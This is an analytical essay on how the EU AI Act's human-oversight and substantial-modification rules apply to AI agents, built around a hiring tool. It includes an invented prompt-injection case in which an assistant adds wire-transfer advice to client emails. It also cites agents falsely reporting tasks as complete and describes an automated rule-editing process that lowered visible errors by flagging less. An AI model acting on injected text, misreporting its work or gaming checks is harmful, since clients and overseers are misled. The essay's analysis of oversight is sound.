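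Baum and colleagues also sort failures by who is responsible for them. The employer is responsible if it forgets to mention career breaks, because the agenda is then inadequate. The vendor is responsible if its software drops an exception when converting the agenda into a usable form, or if the agent doesn't follow a clear agenda. If nobody inspects the results, the employer is responsible, unless the vendor's records are too poor to inspect. These are moral judgements, and Baum and colleagues leave their precise translation into legal fault to later work.

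The principal owes the people affected an explanation even if she did everything her role required, because she had the chance to take precautions. She can owe an explanation without deserving blame. For example, Marta could demand to know why the agenda allowed her rejection, and the answer might show that nobody was at fault.

However, the account so far covers only a single person supervising one or more agents, not several people sharing the task or a principal that is an organisation. In the hiring example, the employer is a company, and the vendor, the HR manager and the recruiter all influence the rules. The practical method may still help them, but the paper doesn't settle how they should divide responsibility.

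Baum and colleagues also do not claim that present agents meet their conditions. They cite a 2026 study that catalogued 11 kinds of failure in agents, including some agents reporting a task as complete when it wasn't. They say organisations should defer using a high-risk agent if anticipatory oversight is necessary and the conditions can't yet be met. They do not say that using it would always violate Article 14, since the required measures depend on each system's risks, autonomy and context.

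They also warn that people can turn agendas and inspections into a ritual. The HR manager might sign a report every month without changing anything, and an auditor who saw only the signatures could mistake this for control. The auditor would learn more by picking a pattern that an inspection found and checking whether someone revised a rule and whether the pattern then changed.

### Real-time and systemic oversight

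Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by what people look at and when they can act. In real-time oversight, a person monitors the system as it works and can change or stop a single output before it causes harm. In systemic oversight, people study results over days or weeks and change the system, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. A further layer, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual duties.

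Editing the career-gap rule is mainly systemic oversight, because the HR manager responds to a pattern across many applications. Once the new rule is in force, the gate lets the recruiter exercise real-time oversight of individual letters.

Systemic oversight begins with evidence from a system in use, whereas anticipatory oversight requires an agenda before the agent starts. The same edit can belong to both if the HR manager responds to last month's rejections by setting conditions for next month's.

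Article 14(4) contains elements of both layers. Monitoring for anomalies under point (a) often requires systemic oversight, while points (d) and (e) require someone who can act on an output or halt the system in use. An employer that has excellent monthly reviews but can't stop today's letters from going out would therefore fall short. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need guardrails set in advance. Their paper offers a template for planning oversight, which teams of the co-authors filled in for four uses of AI, but it doesn't test how well such guardrails work.

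### Logs, rules and evidence

Even systemic oversight needs a standard by which people can judge what they see. Kumar and Jha argue that records of an agent's reasoning and actions produce "data, not oversight" on their own, and that somebody must also specify what the agent may do, what software should flag and when a person should step in. They call this specification the missing layer of AI oversight and think it should supply the standard for enforcing limits, evaluating the agent and alerting people.

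They illustrate this with an invented case at a financial firm. An AI assistant reads news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker hides an instruction in a news item, and the assistant adds advice to wire money to a particular account. A busy manager makes small edits and sends the email. The log records everything the assistant did, but no rule stopped text in a news source from becoming advice to a client.

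The example supports Kumar and Jha's point about logs. It also shows an approval step failing, since the manager had the draft in front of her. But the missing rule is harder to enforce than they suggest. Software can identify where the news came from, but deciding whether a sentence recommends an action takes interpretation, so a classifier might miss a recommendation. A rule engine could enforce a narrower rule, such as holding every draft that contains a bank account number not in the client's file.

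Kumar and Jha also require every enforcement decision to be traceable to a version of the rule, the relevant clause and the person or body responsible for it. They say many organisations instead let individual engineers change system prompts without review or version control. This is their impression from an informal survey of systems. Their prototype has no measured results yet.

Other writers ask for evidence about each action. *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that approving a model before use is not enough for agents. An agent may have permission to read, export and delete data, and each action may look harmless, but together they can amount to data theft. The post proposes that software, rather than a person, allow, refuse or refer every consequential action and record the reason. In the comments, a defender of the post compares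 this to banks, which score every transaction automatically and send a small share to staff.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) interpret Article 14 more strictly, as requiring effective oversight during use. On their reading, it isn't enough for a provider to design a system that people could oversee. The provider needs continuous records of what the agent proposed, which level of oversight applied, whom the system notified, what that person decided and why, and what happened next.

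Demanding a record of human decisions about every action goes further than Articles 12 and 14. Article 14 doesn't mention such records, and Article 12 requires logs of relevant events without saying they must document those decisions. The demand is reasonable for rejection letters, which can deprive someone of a job, but recording human involvement each time the tool opened a CV would mostly add clutter.

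Suppose the engine logs all of the 2,880 actions and holds 36 letters for review because of career gaps. At five minutes each, the recruiter needs three hours to review them. The other 204 letters go out under the rules. Their records might show that version 7 of the rules applied, that the HR manager approved this version in March, and that no condition required a review. This is good evidence that the software applied the rules, but it doesn't show that anyone oversaw the results. To show that, the employer also needs records of the samples people read, the patterns they found and the changes they made.

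In a reply to the forum post, Remy Wehrung objects that the debate about recording an agent's actions can distract from the earlier question of why the agent had permission to take them. Nannini and colleagues describe a practical test from Spain's data protection authority, published in guidance in February 2026. Under this "rule of 2", an agent should have human oversight if it does all three of the following: processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action that affects people.

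The hiring tool would do all of these if it read CVs that may contain hidden instructions, handled applicants' personal details and sent rejections by itself. The employer could remove the tool's permission to send letters and have a recruiter send them, without retraining the model. But if the recruiter sent every letter the tool drafted, the tool's ranking would still determine who was rejected.

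## Who may change the rules, and when must the system be assessed again?

The AI Act does not forbid an employer from editing the rules of a hiring tool it has bought. But some edits require a new conformity assessment, and an employer that makes one takes on the provider's duties. The legal test, called substantial modification, depends on which changes the vendor planned and on how the edit affects the system and its purpose, and it does not mention retraining.

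### Four questions about an edit

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after it has come onto the market or into use, if

not planned AND (affects compliance OR alters the intended purpose)

Together with Articles 25(1) and 43(4), this gives a procedure of four questions:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
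2. If not, does it affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15?
3. Does it alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system? A yes to either this question or the previous one makes the change substantial.
4. Who made it? A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same employer simply goes on using the system. Whoever made the change has to see to the assessment, and becomes the provider if they weren't already.

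The vendor has a good deal of choice on the first question. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that a vendor can assess its system broadly or narrowly at the start, and so decides in advance who will have to reassess it later. The plan presumably has to be specific, because documents that only say employers may change any rule describe no change that the vendor could have tested.

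Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. This provision doesn't obviously cover an HR manager's edit to a sentence, because the system did not learn that change. Such edits hardly require it, though, because Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes from what counts as substantial for every high-risk system.

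The second question is harder because the Act's article and preamble differ. Article 3(23) requires that compliance be "affected", while Recital 128 includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under the recital's wording, almost any edit to a ranking rule could qualify. The article should prevail, but "affected" is still broad. It must include changes that leave the system compliant, because otherwise every substantial modification would make the system unlawful and there would be little point in assessing it again.

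An older EU guide to product rules, the Blue Guide of 2022, defines a substantial modification more narrowly. As CERRE summarises it, a modification is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and calls for new protective measures. On this reading, an edit that only makes rankings fairer would not be substantial. The Blue Guide also says nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

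The provider of an employment system, such as a hiring tool, carries out a new assessment itself, without an outside body. The work consists of producing the evidence and the documents.

### How an employer becomes the provider

A company can become a provider just by writing rules. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and writes a prompt template that takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The chat system was not high-risk, and the company has made no technical change to it. But the company has given it a high-risk purpose, so under Article 25(1)(c) the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

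CERRE is less sure about a company that gives all its staff the same chat system for general use. Recruiters might use it to summarise CVs, and some might ask it to compare candidates systematically. If such use were enough to give the system a high-risk purpose, many ordinary employers would be providers without knowing it.

An employer that has bought a finished hiring tool also becomes its provider under Article 25(1)(b) if it makes a substantial modification. It then needs its own risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system, although it remains the provider for its other customers. Article 25(2) requires the vendor to give the employer the necessary information and reasonable technical access. It is unclear how much this includes, and Punzi and colleagues found that even a vendor may lack evidence about the underlying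 model. CERRE notes that the Act doesn't seem to oblige the employer to tell the vendor about the modification, so the vendor may never learn that its duty to help has begun.

Baum and colleagues left unsettled whether a deployer that writes its own agenda for an agent takes on a provider's duties. Under the four questions, the answer depends mostly on what the vendor planned. If the vendor planned for employers to edit the career-gap rule and tested the effects, the HR manager can correct the rule and her employer remains a deployer. If the vendor didn't plan for such edits, correcting the rule could make her employer a provider. She can still stop the tool and ask the vendor to change the rule, but applicants then have to wait.

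### Five edits to the hiring tool

Suppose the vendor assessed the tool for ranking outside applicants, with an approval gate on every rejection letter. The employer now makes five edits. The answers in the last column are judgements, since no court has applied these provisions yet.

| Edit | What the vendor could have planned | Result if the vendor planned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the rejection letter | Free wording, except for the reason given | Probably not substantial |
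| Raise the score needed for the shortlist | A tested range of scores, with checks for each group | Disputed; depends on the effect |
| Remove the approval gate | Another oversight measure, tested before sale | Probably substantial |
| Favour certain universities | Criteria that the job demonstrably requires | Disputed; probably substantial if many rankings change |
| Use the tool for dismissals | A full assessment for that purpose | Substantial |

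Making the rejection letter friendlier has no bearing on Articles 8 to 15. But if the employer replaces the model's reason with a stock phrase, a classifier that reads only the letter can no longer detect a rejection based on a career gap. That edit disables a safeguard, so it does bear on those articles.

Suppose that, of 240 applicants, 200 have no career gap and 40 have one. At a threshold of 0.60, the tool shortlists 100 of the applicants without a gap (50%) and 16 of those with one (40%). At 0.70, it shortlists 60 (30%) and 4 (10%). Raising the threshold reduces the chance of being shortlisted for applicants with gaps from four-fifths of the others' chance to a third of it, although the employer has changed only one number.

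CERRE discusses a similar case, in which an HR department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu. It says the risk may shift even though the code and training data stay the same, but leaves the question open. A vendor can argue that it foresaw the change because it offered the setting, but foreseeing that customers will move a threshold is different from assessing the value they choose. If the vendor tested only 0.60 and published no permitted range, this objection seems stronger than the vendor's argument.

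An employer may want to replace a recruiter's approval of each letter with a rule that sends letters after 48 hours unless a recruiter objects. Baum and Laux argue that such an arrangement can provide good oversight, so the edited system might still comply with Article 14. The edit still affects compliance, because the vendor's evidence was for a tool that couldn't send a letter without approval. It is less clear whether the system has changed if the software never required approval and the vendor only instructed employers to read each letter. An employer that stops reading them breaks its duty to follow the instructions, but has arguably not changed the AI system. However, CERRE would include changes to oversight arrangements among those that can affect compliance, which supports the opposite view.

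A rule that adds points for a degree from five named universities doesn't change the tool's purpose. It can still disadvantage people who studied abroad or couldn't afford to move, so it may well affect how the system performs for different groups. But the employer could get much the same result by writing "a degree from one of these five universities is an advantage" in the job advertisement, which the vendor designed the model to read with every CV. Equality law applies in either case, but it would be odd to treat the same words as ordinary use in one text box and a substantial modification in another. The vendor could avoid this problem by assessing which kinds of criteria employers may add, wherever they write them.

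Annex III lists recruitment and dismissal separately, with recruitment in point 4(a) and decisions on promotion and termination in point 4(b). CERRE thinks a shift from one listed use to another can be assumed to be a substantial modification. It is less certain about a wider use within one listed purpose, such as extending a tool assessed for entry-level shop jobs to every job in the company.

Even the dismissals case is disputed if the employer edits nothing and only loads its employees' files instead of applicants' CVs. Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system", and the Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider says in its documents. On a literal reading, the employer has misused the tool and broken its duties as a deployer, but hasn't become a provider. That reading would reward the employer for leaving the prompt alone while using the tool for something nobody tested.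 The difficulty disappears if the employer rewrites the prompt to rank employees for redundancy.

### Whether it matters that the change is only text

In a 2025 legal analysis of modified general-purpose models, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg class system prompts as insubstantial changes. For a model this makes sense, because a prompt does not change the weights. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which use computation as the measure, lead to the same result. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. Writing a prompt uses no training computation, so it cannot reach the threshold.

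This threshold is easy to apply, but it determines who is responsible for a model, while the rules on substantial modification concern a high-risk system. The amount of computation is a poor guide to whether a system has been substantially modified. Fine-tuning the hiring tool's model on a few thousand CVs would take far less than a third of the original computation and could still change every ranking. Deleting the line that holds back rejection letters takes no computation and probably requires a new assessment. Hacker and Holweg's classification therefore doesn't carry over directly to the employer's edits.

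Some companies may be tempted to carry it over anyway. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves money. One example is a deployer that steers a high-risk system with text prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that it can deny having made a substantial modification, even when the effect is the same. Companies have a considerable incentive to do this, as Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems.

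They predict this but document no company that has done it. Article 3(23) also gives such a company little support, since its definition depends on the result of a change, not the technique. Enforcement is the greater problem, because fine-tuning leaves training files and a new version of the model, while an employee can edit a prompt in a minute and tell nobody. To compare the effects, an authority would need the old prompt, the new one and test results for both.

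Yew and colleagues also describe a temptation for vendors to define a tool's purpose very narrowly. This leaves the vendor less to test, but makes its customers more likely to step outside that purpose and become providers themselves. For an employer, a long list of forbidden edits in the contract may therefore be as much a warning sign as a sign that the vendor is careful.

CERRE proposes three tests for whether a change affects compliance: whether it adds a function that creates new or greater risks, whether it significantly changes how well the system does its task, and whether it significantly changes other qualities, such as bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret the output. The report sorts changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation. Its examples include revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities and altered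 filters and safety thresholds. Under CERRE's approach, a text edit can therefore be a substantial modification, though not every edit is.

CERRE also warns that too broad a reading would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient test, gave support or input to the series in which the report appears, although CERRE says the views are the author's own. The argument still has merit, because employers would correct the career-gap rule less often if every correction required a new assessment.

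A lenient test has a cost, which CERRE recognises. Suppose a company treats an edit as insignificant if applicants with career gaps keep at least 95% of their previous chance of reaching the shortlist. Ten edits in a row could each pass, and their chance would fall from 20% to

20% × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 12%

CERRE suggests that the authorities consider a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, and weigh its benefit against the extra work. A vendor could get most of that benefit more simply by comparing each new version with the one it originally assessed, rather than with the previous one.

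### A study of tested rule changes

The vendor could also plan a method for changing rules, with limits on what may change and a test that every change must pass. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates this for credit checks, another high-risk use. The "harness" is everything around the model that directs its behavior, including its instructions and the logic for calling tools. Software may rewrite the harness by itself in this design, but the weights stay fixed.

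The simulated system screens 23,000 alerts about company owners and flags an alert if the type of concern is relevant and the owner holds at least 25% of the company. The supervisor reinterprets the rule after 70% of the alerts. Depending on the run, the threshold rises, certain concerns no longer count, or the threshold applies to the owner's effective stake through a chain of companies. Each kind of change has three degrees of severity, with ten runs at each degree, for a total of 90 runs. After the change, the old harness flags too many alerts.

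One process proposes small edits, such as a higher threshold. If it gets nowhere three times in a row, another process tries replacing the whole check with a different one from a fixed library. A proposal takes effect only if it passes two tests on past cases. The first measures the improvement:

improvement = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Here *b* is the number of errors the edit removes, *c* the number it introduces, and *n* the number of cases in which that kind of error was possible. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement must lie entirely above zero. To limit damage elsewhere, the second test allows at most 0.5% of the cases that the old harness got right to become wrong. The software records each decision before any edit takes effect, in a log that reveals later tampering.

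In one run, the software proposed to stop treating formal designations as a reason to flag anyone. Among 4,561 harmless cases, this change removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it also turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) into errors by clearing people the system should have flagged, so the second test blocked it.

| | With the two tests | With a check of recent visible errors only |
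|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted edits that increased errors on separate past cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 of 90 | 49 of 90 |

The weaker check failed because analysts reviewed every flagged alert but only 5% of the cleared ones. They saw the false alarms but few of the wrongly cleared alerts, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to flag less.

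A hiring tool has the same weakness. Suppose the recruiter approves 270 of the 300 rejection letters that the career-gap rule has held. Deleting the rule would save her 270 unnecessary checks, but it would also let through the 30 rejections she did not approve, and few people would ever know. An employer that wants to loosen a rule should therefore test the edit on past cases whose right answer it knows, including letters that no rule held.

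Akhtyamov also found two ways in which the tests can block good changes. When the past cases kept their labels from the old rule, the software rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 instances of the exactly correct edit. People must first write down the new rule and relabel the old cases by it, so they still decide what counts as right. In the most severe version of the ownership change, the 0.5% limit was so strict that the correct edit passed in only five of ten runs. With a 1% limit, all ten runs succeeded.

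The study has large gaps. All the data are synthetic, neither the system nor the process that proposes edits contains a language model, and the library includes the right answer. The zero in the table is weak evidence, because the separate cases closely resemble those used for the tests. The data also don't record gender, ethnicity or anything similar, so the study can't show whether tested edits are fair. In hiring, the vendor would have to add a test for each group of applicants.

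The legal idea is more promising than the numbers. Before sale, a vendor can describe a fixed set of possible edits and a fixed test in its technical documentation. Later edits within that set are then planned changes. An engine that rewrites its own instructions may even fit the provision on systems that continue to learn, since recital 128 describes these as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. Akhtyamov presents this as a design argument, and no supervisor has reviewed it.

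### Updates nobody can see into, and drift

A system can change even if the employer edits none of its rules. In another of CERRE's variants, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly alters the tool's accuracy. The vendor made the change, so the employer doesn't become a provider. Whether the vendor needs a new assessment depends on whether the original one covered such a replacement in advance. Retraining can have side effects on cases unrelated to its purpose, so a plan containing only "we will update the model" seems too vague.

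The recruiter may not be able to tell what has changed. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has altered a system's reasoning or behaviour. It particularly affects experienced users. A recruiter who has learned over two years that the tool misreads part-time work may keep correcting for an error that no longer exists, and miss a new one. One remedy Hatherley discusses is to explain how the old and new versions would treat the same case. In Marta's case, the recruiter could be shown that the old version ranked her 212th and the new one 140th, with the reasons for each ranking. The same comparison would help after an edit to the system prompt.

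A change to one system can also affect another. CERRE describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the rating to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward program, which no one has modified, now receives ratings on a different scale from the one its own vendor tested, and may miss patients who are getting worse. The employer could face the same problem if it fed the hiring tool's scores into separate software that schedules interviews.

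An agent's behaviour can change without any update if it keeps notes on earlier tasks or relies on websites and databases that change. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini and colleagues argue that untraceable drift of this kind is hard to reconcile with the requirements for high-risk systems. The four questions assume that somebody made a change at some moment, but with drift there may be no edit to examine and no obvious person to hold responsible.

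An agent's purpose can also change without anyone intending it. CERRE gives the example of a general-purpose agent, connected to a company's systems, that begins to contribute to high-risk tasks although nobody deployed it for them. Article 25(1)(c) fits this case poorly because it presupposes that someone modified the purpose. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat interconnected agents as a single system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This can establish that the combination is high-risk, but not who has to assess it.

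The practical defence is to measure the system's behaviour regularly, even when nobody has edited anything. Akhtyamov recommends keeping the model version fixed, recording what each tool returns and repeatedly running the same test prompts. The hiring tool's vendor could have it rank the same 200 test CVs every week. If applicants with career gaps began to fall in the ranking, the vendor would know something had changed and could look for the cause before deciding whether the change was substantial.

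### The missing guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE described them as forthcoming, and they don't seem to have appeared by late November. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November reports other work on the Act but not these guidelines. CERRE would like them to include lists of changes that do and don't qualify, as EU guidance on medical software already does. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, defines substantial modification in nearly the same way, and the Commission's draft guidance on it works through examples of software updates. Both sets of guidance are useful models for how to write the guidelines, but security updates raise few questions about fairness to job applicants.

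The guidelines may matter less at first for tools that are already on the market when the requirements start to apply. Such a tool never had an initial conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no plan to compare an edit with. The test is instead whether its design changes significantly, which according to Legal 500 is judged for each type and model. A single employer's new threshold is unlikely to change the design of a whole product. If the vendor gives every customer a version that sends rejections by itself, the design has probably changed, and the tool would then have to meet all the requirements, including human oversight.
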